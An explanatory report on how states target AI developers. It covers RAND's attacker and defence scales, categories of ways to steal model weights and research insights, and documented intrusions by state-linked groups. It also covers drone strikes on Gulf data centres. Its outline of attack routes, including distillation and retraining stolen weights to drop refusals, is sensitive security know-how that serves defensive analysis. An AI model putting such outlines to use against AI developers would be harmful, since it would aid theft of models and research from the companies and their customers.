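# Nation-state targeting of AI developers: what states seek, how they gain access and the methods they use

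## The companies, the attackers and a scale for comparing them

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. Governments increasingly see what these developers hold as worth stealing, and investigators have accused several states, China most often, of trying to steal it or of benefiting when someone else stole it. Some cases involve ordinary hacking. In others, an employee copied files, and in a few of those it is unclear whether any government was involved.

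An AI developer has other things worth stealing besides its models. It has research, much of it unpublished, and training data. It runs or rents data centres full of specialised chips. Its staff could describe much of the research from memory. Its customers, including other companies and government agencies, send it questions and documents they would not want a rival to read.

The model is a very large mathematical function. Engineers choose its general structure, called the architecture, and fill it with more or less arbitrary numbers. Training then runs enormous quantities of text through the function on thousands of chips. At each step, the training program compares the model's prediction of the next fragment of text with the actual one and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. By the end, these numbers, called the model weights, hold what the model has learned. Further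 training, often on people's ratings of its answers, turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. The company saves the weights as a file, loads copies onto servers and gives customers access through an API, an interface that receives requests from their programs. The servers run each request through the weights and return only the answer, so customers never receive the file.

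*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US policy research institute RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or fragments of words. Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The weights of a leading model already took up terabytes, so copying them out is hard to hide. But the company can't keep them only on disconnected machines, because the servers that run the model have to stay online for customers.

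Research is harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines these insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight might be a way of cleaning training data, a training recipe, or a trick that makes a finished model run faster. Insights are found in code, documents, chat logs and people's memories, and some fit into a few sentences. The RAND team argues that a stolen insight can improve every model a thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips and engineers to use it.

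### Which states, and how anyone knows

China, Russia, North Korea and Iran dominate public accounts of state hacking. TrendAI's October 2026 study, *From State AI Ecosystems to Global APT Cyberthreats*, focuses on the same four. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's name for a patient, well-resourced hacking group.) The evidence that they target AI developers in particular is much stronger for some of the four than for others.

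The evidence of state targeting is strongest for China. Google's researchers reported in September 2026 that Chinese hackers were targeting proprietary AI research and models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*. The victims included AI companies and organisations that only use AI, in government, the military, healthcare and the media. Estimates of China's overall hacking effort are rougher. RAND cites a 2023 statement by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Wray was addressing the congressional subcommittee that funds the FBI, so he may have had a reason to overstate the threat.

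North Korea allegedly spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget on hacking, or roughly $400 million to $800 million, again according to RAND. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports Google's findings on both countries, which describe hackers using AI platforms to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks. Russia is on the list mostly for operations against governments and infrastructure. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds breach, discovered in 2020, in which the intruders forged the tokens that prove a user's identity to Microsoft's cloud.

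The evidence of Iranian targeting is weaker. The US Department of Justice has charged former Google engineers with moving hundreds of files, including trade secrets, to an outside messaging platform and then to personal devices. The secrets concerned processors for Pixel phones, not AI models, and SpaceDaily reported that it was not clear who in Iran received the information.

A state-sponsored group works for a government or on its orders. Security companies often use looser words, such as "aligned" or "linked", when hackers clearly serve a country's interests but nobody has shown who directs them. Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an attack. Analysts compare the malicious software, the servers it contacts, the choice of victims and the hours the attackers work, sometimes along with secret intelligence, and then state their confidence, commonly as low, moderate or high. Attackers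 can fake some of these clues, and attribution is harder still when a government works through contractors or criminals.

The kind of accusation therefore matters. On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times*, citing US officials, reported that hackers tied to China had used an AI hacking tool called Artex to break into several US agencies. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* carried the story with the Chinese embassy's reply that China opposes hacking and that others use the issue to smear it. These reports contain a second-hand account of officials' suspicions and a denial. The charges against the former Google engineers go further because prosecutors have made specific claims that a court will test.

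Linwei Ding, another former Google engineer, was convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The US Department of Justice showed that he had copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material on Google's AI work to a personal account while founding a company in China. Under US law, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. It does not require that the government asked for the theft, so the verdict leaves open whether anyone in the Chinese government did.

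A fifth country, Saudi Arabia, comes up because of one pending case, and the suggestion that its government was involved has weakened. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, in October 2026 over a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. Prosecutors called the matter a national security concern and pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reported. In November they told the court they knew of no evidence of espionage or of work for a foreign government. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Alfozan is charged with intercepting private conversations and has pleaded not guilty. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

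### RAND's scale

A security team learns little from knowing that its attacker is a state, because one government can run a cheap phishing campaign and a years-long special operation at the same time. RAND therefore classified operations instead of countries. Its five operational capacity (OC) levels describe roughly how many people an operation is equivalent to, how long they work and what their budget is. Its five security levels (SL) describe the defence that should hold against operations at each OC level.

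| Attacker | Comparable to | Budget for the operation | Typical cases | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
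| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops criminal syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most of these |
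| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations a leading state ranks highest | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these |

The steps between levels are uneven, with headcount growing tenfold and the budget a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. The budgets leave out what a state has already built. RAND notes that an agency with its own stock of hacking tools pays far less for its next operation than an outsider starting from nothing would. OC4 operations are routine for the top cyber-capable nations, each of which can run more than 100 a year.

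RAND put lone employees and criminal gangs together in OC3, although they have little in common, because defending against either costs about the same. The defensive measures only partly overlap.

The wording of the defences is deliberately more cautious at higher levels. SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to work, and RAND judged in 2024 that it was not yet achievable. Reviews that the *Financial Times* cited in December 2026 still found Anthropic's and OpenAI's models vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same five attackers but drew up separate levels for research insights, so a company can aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its research if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

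AI is making the headcounts less useful. Google has warned that AI gives attackers with few resources the reach of a nation-state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). The definitions allow for some of this because they cover operations *comparable to* ten professionals, so three people with good AI agents might qualify. The list of who typically operates at each level goes out of date faster than the definitions.

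### The ways in

RAND calls each distinct way of getting at a protected asset an attack vector. The 2024 report lists 38 vectors for stealing weights, and the 2026 report lists 44 for stealing insights. Both group them into the same nine categories.

| Category | What the attacker does | Weights (2024) | Insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Makes the company's machines carry out the attacker's commands, usually through a software flaw | 4 | 3 |
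| Compromising credentials | Obtains and uses genuine passwords, keys or tokens | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining access control | Breaks the encryption or login system itself | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing access control | Finds a way round it, such as a forgotten copy or a misconfigured database | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | Exploits machine-learning software, or works back from a model's answers | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | Bribes, blackmails, plants or draws out people | 5 | 7 |
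| Non-trivial access to data or networks | Eavesdrops, taps lines or reads signals that leak from equipment | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | Gets to the machines, by stealth or by force | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain | Comes in through suppliers, their products or shared code | 3 | 4 |

The four categories of conventional hacking at the top fall from 15 vectors to 10, while human intelligence, eavesdropping and physical access together rise from 15 to 25. Part of the change comes from how the lists divide up the vectors. The rest arises because a researcher can reveal an insight such as a training trick in conversation, which is impossible with terabytes of weights.

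Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their 44 vectors as the 38 from the 2024 list plus six new ones, but the two lists differ in other ways. Password-guessing and distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, appear only in the 2024 list. Seduction and front operations appear only in the later list, though the team marks neither as new.

RAND included an attack vector in its 2024 list if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. Without such evidence, RAND included a vector if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them testified to cases that remain secret. The researchers interviewed 32 experts according to the methods chapter, or 31 according to the conclusion. Eight were senior security staff at leading AI companies, six held other senior posts at those companies, and six were government security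 specialists. Only two specialised in insider threats.

With these experts' help, the team scored every vector from 1 to 5 at each level of attacker. A score represents the likelihood that a single operation at that level could carry out the attack against an average technology company with SL1 defences. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't reach them. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If one attempt has a one-in-ten chance, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts works is about 65 per cent.

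These numbers are expert judgments. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND had encouraged them to concentrate on scores they disagreed with. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND calls the results a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, the levels most relevant to states. They disagreed even more about defence. Some thought SL3 would hold against everybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND suspects that its scores are too low, since the most advanced attacks seldom become public. That is a fair point, but it also means that outsiders can't check the scores where they matter most.

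The 2026 scores are based on less expert input. Twenty experts took part in a May 2025 workshop, ten in San Francisco and ten remotely, and the team interviewed eight experts individually. Participants gave yes-or-no ratings, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined and converted to the five-point scale. A middling score can therefore mean that the experts were evenly split, not that they thought the attack moderately hard. The judgements were also more than a year old when RAND published them in July 2026. Both sets of scores are a reasonable guide to which attacks almost anyone could carry out, but a much weaker guide to what a leading intelligence service can do.

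Both teams scored vectors one at a time, but a real campaign usually combines several. A clear example in RAND's catalogue is the break-in at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. The attackers began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee hadn't installed the update. The attackers used the flaw to install a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. It captured the employee's password, and they used it to get into sensitive LastPass material. Installing the update would have closed that route, though the attackers might have tried others.

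## What states want from AI developers

An attacker's route depends on what they want, which depends on what they already have. An intelligence service that wants to read a minister's correspondence may need only one customer's password. A rival AI developer with plenty of chips may care most about how a competitor trains its models, while a government short of chips may prefer to obtain a trained model.

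### Model weights

Someone who steals the weights of a leading model avoids the cost of training it and also escapes the developer's control. A developer can log a customer's requests, refuse them or close the account, but it can't do any of this with a copy running on someone else's servers. The thief can also train the copy further for their own purposes, including to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

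The thief still mainly needs chips, though perhaps fewer than one would think. Current AI chips typically have 100 to 300 gigabytes of fast memory, so one copy of a two-terabyte model needs roughly 7 to 20 of them. Serving millions of people takes vastly more, but a state doesn't need to do that to look for software flaws or sort through intercepted messages. The thief also needs some engineers and the code that describes the model's architecture, because the weights are unusable without a description of how they fit together.

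Stolen weights lose value because the copy doesn't improve, while better methods keep making it cheaper to train an equally good model from scratch. Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million. At the rate of progress RAND reports (explained in a later part), matching it would cost about $71 million a year later and $25 million a year after that, if chip prices stayed the same. The savings from stealing it would fall accordingly. A stolen model may stay useful for longer than these sums suggest. If it is good at finding software flaws, it will go on finding them in any system whose owner hasn't fixed them.

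### Algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable strategically than any single model, because a stolen method remains useful in later models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. A thief who learned of the technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have used it to make every later language model more usable.

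The example also shows how long it can take to put an idea to use. Researchers published the basic method in 2017, and OpenAI's paper on using it to make language models follow instructions came out in 2022. A thief with an early copy of the 2017 paper would still have had much of those five years' work to do.

A state that steals an insight about training needs computing power, data and skilled staff to use it. A recipe for a training run on tens of thousands of chips is of little direct use to a government that has a few hundred, though it could sell the recipe or pass it to a better-equipped ally. But techniques for improving a model after its main training, or for getting better answers from a finished one, often require few enough resources that a small team can apply them to a model anyone can download.

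Good methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. The RAND team cites DeepSeek, which reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. The model competed with leading American models on several tests, which the team attributes at least partly to better algorithms, including distillation. That figure understates the full cost of developing the model because it excludes earlier research and trial runs. Analysts put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

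### What a year's head start is worth

Research that RAND cites found that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, methods improve by a factor of about 2.8 a year, which RAND rounds to three. A developer using this year's methods therefore gets roughly as much from one chip as it would have got from three with last year's. Researchers call this a gain in *effective compute*.

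If a thief obtained today every method the field will be using in a year, each $100 million they spent on training would do the work of $283 million. Nobody can steal a whole field's progress, so it is more realistic to estimate the value of one method. Improvements multiply each other, so a method that supplies half of a year's progress would multiply the value of training spending by the square root of 2.83, making $100 million do the work of about $168 million. A method that supplies a tenth would multiply it by the tenth root, for about $111 million.

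| What the thief gets a year early | Effective compute rises by a factor of | $100 million of training does the work of | Progress gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the year's progress | 2.8 | $283 million | 12 months |
| A method supplying half of it | 1.7 | $168 million | 6 months |
| A method supplying a tenth of it | 1.1 | $111 million | About 5 weeks |

The value of the theft therefore depends on the thief's training budget. The method in the bottom row is worth $11 million to someone who spends $100 million on training that year and $1.1 billion to someone who spends $10 billion. The advantage in new training runs ends once everyone else has the method, but models trained before then remain better than they would have been.

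These estimates are rough. The data end in 2023, and progress may be faster or slower now. The threefold figure also includes published methods, which states don't need to steal, and outsiders can't tell how much of the current yearly gain comes from secret ones.

Chips are the larger part of a leader's advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Better methods multiply that gain by three, so effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. A developer one year behind on both counts has about a fifteenth of the leader's effective compute. Stealing a full year's worth of methods would raise that to a fifth and close about five months of the twelve-month gap. The developer would have to buy, build or rent chips to close the other seven.

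An insight can lose its value when something better replaces it or other researchers find it on their own. The RAND team says that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Weights are more useful to a thief who needs a capability now, while insights are more useful to one who intends to keep building models and has the means to do so. This distinction is imperfect because weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. It would also weaken if a stolen model were good at AI research, since the thief could use copies of it to look for new methods.

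### Data, access and plans

Like training methods, training data is of little use to a thief without the chips to train a model. A thief can collect much of the public web without breaking into anything, so data that a developer has paid for or gathered privately is more attractive, such as experts' step-by-step solutions to problems, people's ratings of answers, and conversations with users. This data probably stays useful longer than a training trick, because it can be used again to train each new model.

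A government needs no chips to use customer data, because it can just read it. How long the data stays useful depends on what it contains. A password pasted into a chat works until the owner changes it, but a record of an official's illness or debts could be useful for blackmail decades later. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, says China-linked groups break into technology companies partly to reach their customers' systems.

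Some thieves want only to use a model. Developers keep certain models to themselves, limit others to approved customers and refuse service in some countries, including China. A stolen account gets around the customer and country restrictions, and the thief needs almost no computing power because the model runs on the developer's servers. Some thieves now search the settings files of AI coding tools for keys to paid services. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Google's September 2026 finding that average underground prices for AI accounts had more than doubled that year. These markets serve criminals as well as states, so the prices are evidence of demand in general.

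Stolen access is the shortest-lived of these targets, because it ends when the company closes the account. The company can also record every request. That may explain why a Chinese-linked group that Google calls UNC6508 has run freely available models inside its victims' cloud systems. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that this gives the hackers the victim's computing power and lets outsiders see less of what they are doing. A thief with lasting access to a restricted model could also collect enough answers for distillation.

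From a company's plans, a rival government can learn the next model's abilities, the size of a chip order or perhaps a military contract, and roughly when to expect them. Most of this information loses its value within months, once the company announces it. Records of failed experiments stay useful for longer. A competitor who knew which ideas had failed could skip some of the research and trial runs that DeepSeek excluded from its $5.6 million training cost estimate. Reading these records requires expertise but no special equipment.

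### Discoveries that weaken encryption

Unpublished discoveries became a more serious target in 2026. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a useful time without the key. AI models have become very good at mathematics, and if one finds a shortcut to solving such a problem, the shortcut could be used to read other people's encrypted data.

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, advised operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. This is encryption designed to resist both ordinary computers and future quantum computers, which could break some of today's encryption. AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current systems, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing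 AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA called these weaknesses and advances in quantum computing a "significant threat" to the systems that protect sensitive information. An American official declined to name the companies, but said the warning did not concern the theoretical findings Anthropic had published earlier that week.

In a joint statement with two other government bodies, the NSA also said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography now in use. The two statements are consistent if the weaknesses are expensive to exploit or affect only some systems, but the government hasn't said so. If they are expensive to exploit, a major intelligence service could still afford to do it.

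To use a stolen discovery of this kind, a state would need encrypted messages and computing power, though nobody outside has been able to judge how much computing power. Many intelligence services already have the messages. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in order to decrypt it later. If a state copied a foreign ministry's traffic in 2024 and learned in 2027 how to break that type of encryption, it could read the 2024 traffic even if the ministry had upgraded in 2026, because upgrading protects only new messages. The discovery would therefore stay valuable until organisations had switched and the secrets they sent before switching no longer mattered. Switching could take a while, since the NSA's six-step list begins with an inventory of the cryptography an organisation is using, as R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo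 Mean?* (2026) points out.

No public case shows a state trying to steal one of these discoveries. But AI companies have recently proved hackable, so a code-breaking method on their servers may be open to theft. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* draws the same inference, which seems sound because intelligence services have always wanted to read other countries' messages. Even a government without AI chips might want such a method if it ran on ordinary computers.

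### Evidence of demand

CrowdStrike attributed 58.5 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector between April 2025 and March 2026 to groups linked to China, 22 per cent to North Korea, 14.6 per cent to Iran and 4.9 per cent to Russia, according to TechInformed. The sector includes makers of hardware, chips and software as well as IT consultancies, so AI developers are a small part of it at most.

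The percentages are shares of the intrusions that CrowdStrike saw and could attribute, and there may not have been many. They exactly match 24, 9, 6 and 2 cases out of 41. Larger totals would also fit, but if the total was 41, a few cases would change the shares noticeably.

CrowdStrike also left out its most active North Korean group, Famous Chollima, whose members take remote IT jobs under false identities, because it would have skewed the breakdown. That group accounted for 47 per cent of all state-sponsored cases in a separate count of intrusions in which an attacker worked by hand inside the victim's systems. If the same proportion applied to the first count, China's share would drop to about 31 per cent. The two counts may not be comparable, so this calculation only illustrates how much China's share depends on the exclusion.

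CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, uses stronger wording for wider audiences. Its blog post calls AI capabilities "likely a high-value target" for China, while the title of its press release says China is stealing AI capabilities that it can't build. The examples in the blog post better fit the more cautious wording. One Chinese-linked group targeted email systems in East and Southeast Asia that might give access to government communications, and another tried common passwords at more than 340 organisations in many industries. This is good evidence that Chinese-linked groups often break into technology companies, but weaker evidence that they do so to obtain AI.

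UNC6508 is a better-documented case. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, June 2026) describes Google's findings. The hackers got into servers at American and Canadian institutions through REDCap, a program that medical researchers use for surveys and databases. At one research institution, they got in in September 2023, collected users' passwords for more than a year and used them to take over an administrator's account. They then added an email rule that secretly copied matching messages to a Gmail account. The rule contained nearly 150 search terms, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S., Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*.

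Those terms are unusually direct evidence of what a group wanted, since somebody had to write them down. They covered AI, military operations in the Indo-Pacific, uncrewed vehicles, offensive hacking programmes and medical research. One term was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that broke out in Guangdong province in July 2025. Google described the victims as various medical organisations, including military health institutions, and named no AI developer among them. The hackers evidently wanted AI research and searched for it in the mailboxes they could access.

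Google attributes the activity to UNC6508 with high confidence because the same malware, overlapping infrastructure and similar victims recur. Whitsell and colleagues base the link to China on priorities that match those of earlier Chinese state espionage, and they give no separate level of confidence for it. Beijing regularly denies carrying out or condoning hacking. In September Google added that the group was also researching vulnerabilities in AI models, Gizmodo reported. That is slightly closer to targeting AI developers, although the group might be studying a model's weaknesses only to make it help with hacking.

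### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model

The International AI Safety Report, a review by independent experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. That may no longer be literally true. Mitchell describes a case in which extortionists took drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish them. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated the theft. Mitchell doesn't say whether the stolen model included its weights, though the extortion would make less sense without them. He doesn't link the theft to any state.

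For the companies that train the leading general-purpose models, the finding still appears to hold in early December 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in February 2026, recorded no direct attacks on frontier models by state-type hacking groups, which supports the finding at least for the end of 2025. The thefts in Mitchell's account of Google's September findings include source code and prompts taken from a company that specialises in AI-generated media, again for extortion, but no leading general-purpose model.

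It is hard to know how reassuring this is. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. Companies that do notice have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and intelligence agencies may not want to reveal how they learned of a theft. UNC6508 stayed inside one institution for more than two years, and even after the discovery, Whitsell told CyberScoop that Google did not know the full extent of the campaign. But a medical survey server is a poor comparison for the systems that hold a leading model, and a few copied emails are easier to hide than terabytes of weights.

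How much a lack of news should reassure anyone depends on how often such thefts become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has copied a leading model's weights. If half of such thefts became public within a year, a year without news should lower the estimate to about 11 per cent. If only one in ten did, the estimate should fall only to about 18 per cent. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. The public record is probably a better guide to criminals than to spies, since an extortionist has to tell the victim about the theft to get paid, while a state gains most if nobody finds out.

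## Data centres and military contracts as targets

Some states have reasons to damage AI developers openly as well as to copy their models in secret. Theft helps a state catch up with its rivals, while disruption slows the rivals down. If effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, as RAND's figures imply, a developer that lost half its chips would be set back about three months. A state at war may care more about cutting off a service that the developer provides to the enemy's army, or about scaring the investors who pay for new data centres.

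To do any of this, the state has to find out where the computing is done, who uses it, and which power lines, water supplies and cables it depends on. This information can be useful even if no attack follows, since the number of chips a company runs is a good clue to the size of the models it can train.

### Ways to attack a computing site

To destroy a data centre, a state needs to know its location, have a weapon that can reach it and be willing to commit an act of war. Data centres are seldom hard to find, because they are large, fixed and visible from space. The weapon can be cheap. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could take out. His figure probably understates the cost of an attack, since common estimates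 put Iran's Shahed drones at $20,000 or more and one drone usually damages only part of a site. But even a hundred drones at $50,000 each would cost $5 million, or one four-thousandth of the price of the facility.

An attacker can also stop the chips from working without damaging them, by cutting off the electricity, the cooling or the fibre-optic cables, or by hacking the systems that control them. How much this hurts an AI developer depends on what the chips were doing. Training programs regularly save their progress, so a power cut erases the work done since the last save and delays the run for as long as the chips stand idle. If the chips were serving customers, those customers lose service immediately unless the developer has spare capacity elsewhere.

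Threats require the fewest resources. They work if owners, lenders and insurers believe them, which is more likely if the state has already carried out an attack or shows detailed knowledge of a site.

A state can prepare for a crisis by breaking into a network in peacetime and staying there quietly. This takes patience and skill, and the victim may see no damage for years. American agencies said in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems in this way, and in some cases had kept access for at least five years. China denied it. The agencies didn't list AI data centres among the victims, but data centres need electricity and often water. Leaked documents also appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure (Martin, 2026,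 *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another strike damaged an AWS site in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed the damage to all three sites and said that about 60 of its services in the region were disrupted, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

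Cloud companies protect themselves against fires and power cuts by dividing each region into *availability zones*, separate sites that can take over from one another. The strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists among the consequences outages reported by three large Emirati banks and the failure of Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery app. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, but some banks, hospitals and government agencies couldn't legally move their data abroad, so they had to wait.

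The strikes were very probably deliberate. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that Iran had been hitting targets in the Gulf fairly precisely and that a data centre is a large target. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which runs its missile programme, also told state media that it wanted to identify the role these sites played in supporting enemy military operations. Hitting a site and watching which services fail can reveal something about that role, but the results are hard to interpret because AWS customers can move their work elsewhere.

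Some of the later claims are less certain. The *Financial Times* reported another drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April, according to NDTV. Bahrain's Interior Ministry reported a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, and the IRGC claimed responsibility, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility* (2026). Amazon later said that it had lost a second Bahrain zone in April, which is consistent with these reports. On 2 April, Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Dubai's government called the reports "fake news", according to Ata and Hilotin's *Dubai denies reports of an IRGC 'attack' on an Oracle data centre*. It later confirmed that debris had hit Oracle's building, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). The denial was therefore too broad, but the debris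 doesn't confirm Iran's claim.

Strikes also hit data centres in Iran. One on 11 March hit a Tehran data centre belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, which pays the salaries of much of the Iranian military. An apparent cyberattack had disrupted the bank's services the day before, The Jerusalem Post reported. On 6 April, according to Iranian state media, an American-Israeli strike damaged a data centre at Sharif University of Technology that supports Iran's AI platform. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reported that claim and Israel's explanation that it was targeting military infrastructure inside universities. Of all the strikes in the war, this one came closest to hitting a country's own AI work, though nobody has shown that AI was the reason for it.

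### The threat to Stargate

The first phase of Stargate UAE is a $30 billion computing site in Abu Dhabi, built for OpenAI and its partners. In early April the Iranian military released a video threatening the site's "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure as it had threatened to, according to TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The video included a map that supposedly showed the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight."

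Reuters reported in September that the data centre's location, near an air base that hosts American troops, had not been publicly known. Two people familiar with the project confirmed that Iran had identified it correctly (carried in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). It is unclear how Iran found the site, but it may not have needed spies, since anyone can buy satellite images of a large construction project in a desert.

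Six people told Reuters that the UAE was quietly changing its plans for the wider project around Stargate, a campus of 26 square kilometres designed to draw 5 gigawatts. Four of them said it would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and underground buildings, perhaps with the most sensitive military data inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. Reuters could not determine how much the changes would cost or how long they would delay the project. The threat to Stargate appears to have contributed to this major redesign, even though Reuters mentioned no strike on the site itself. The strikes on Amazon had made the threat believable.

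The war paused in June when the two sides signed an agreement, but fighting soon resumed. On 21 July the IRGC said that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Nobody could independently verify this at the time (Altawell, 2026, *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). CNN later reported that satellite images showed extensive damage to an AWS facility there, and that Amazon declined to comment (republished by Egypt Independent, 2026, as *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*). The Bahrain region had been unavailable since April, so the July strike probably disrupted little service.

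On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of the three UAE zones, and that it had exhausted every option for recovering data stored only in Bahrain. The damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand," according to a statement quoted in The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most Bahrain customers had already moved their work because Amazon had been urging them to leave since March. They had about a month between the loss of the first zone and the second, which a better-coordinated attack might not have allowed.

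Iran continued its threats in late November, when Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran could strike American data centres under construction in the region if the United States resumed the war. He predicted an economic crisis worse than the one in 1929. According to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*, he named no sites and didn't say that anyone had ordered an attack.

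### How concentrated AI computing is

Rezaei's prediction is far-fetched. Only about 3 per cent of the world's commercial data centres are in the Middle East, according to the telecoms research firm TeleGeography. Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf* reports that analysts consulted by CNN expected serious harm to Gulf economies but not to the American one. The analysts were also concerned about undersea cables, since a data centre without a connection is of little use to customers abroad. The six cable systems that cross the Strait of Hormuz carry less than 1 per cent of the world's international bandwidth, but they run close together in Omani waters, so one operation might cut several. Repair ships would then need calm seas, insurance and some assurance that nobody would attack them.

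The sites that Iran hit were general-purpose cloud facilities, and no AI developer is publicly known to have lost a model or a training run, so the strikes are only indirect evidence of how an attack would affect a leading developer. Backup sites in the same small country can all fail in the same war. This matters for AI because training a large model requires tens of thousands of chips, which developers usually put close together so that they can constantly exchange results. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion for 1 gigawatt, the first 200 megawatts would represent about $6 billion of equipment and buildings.

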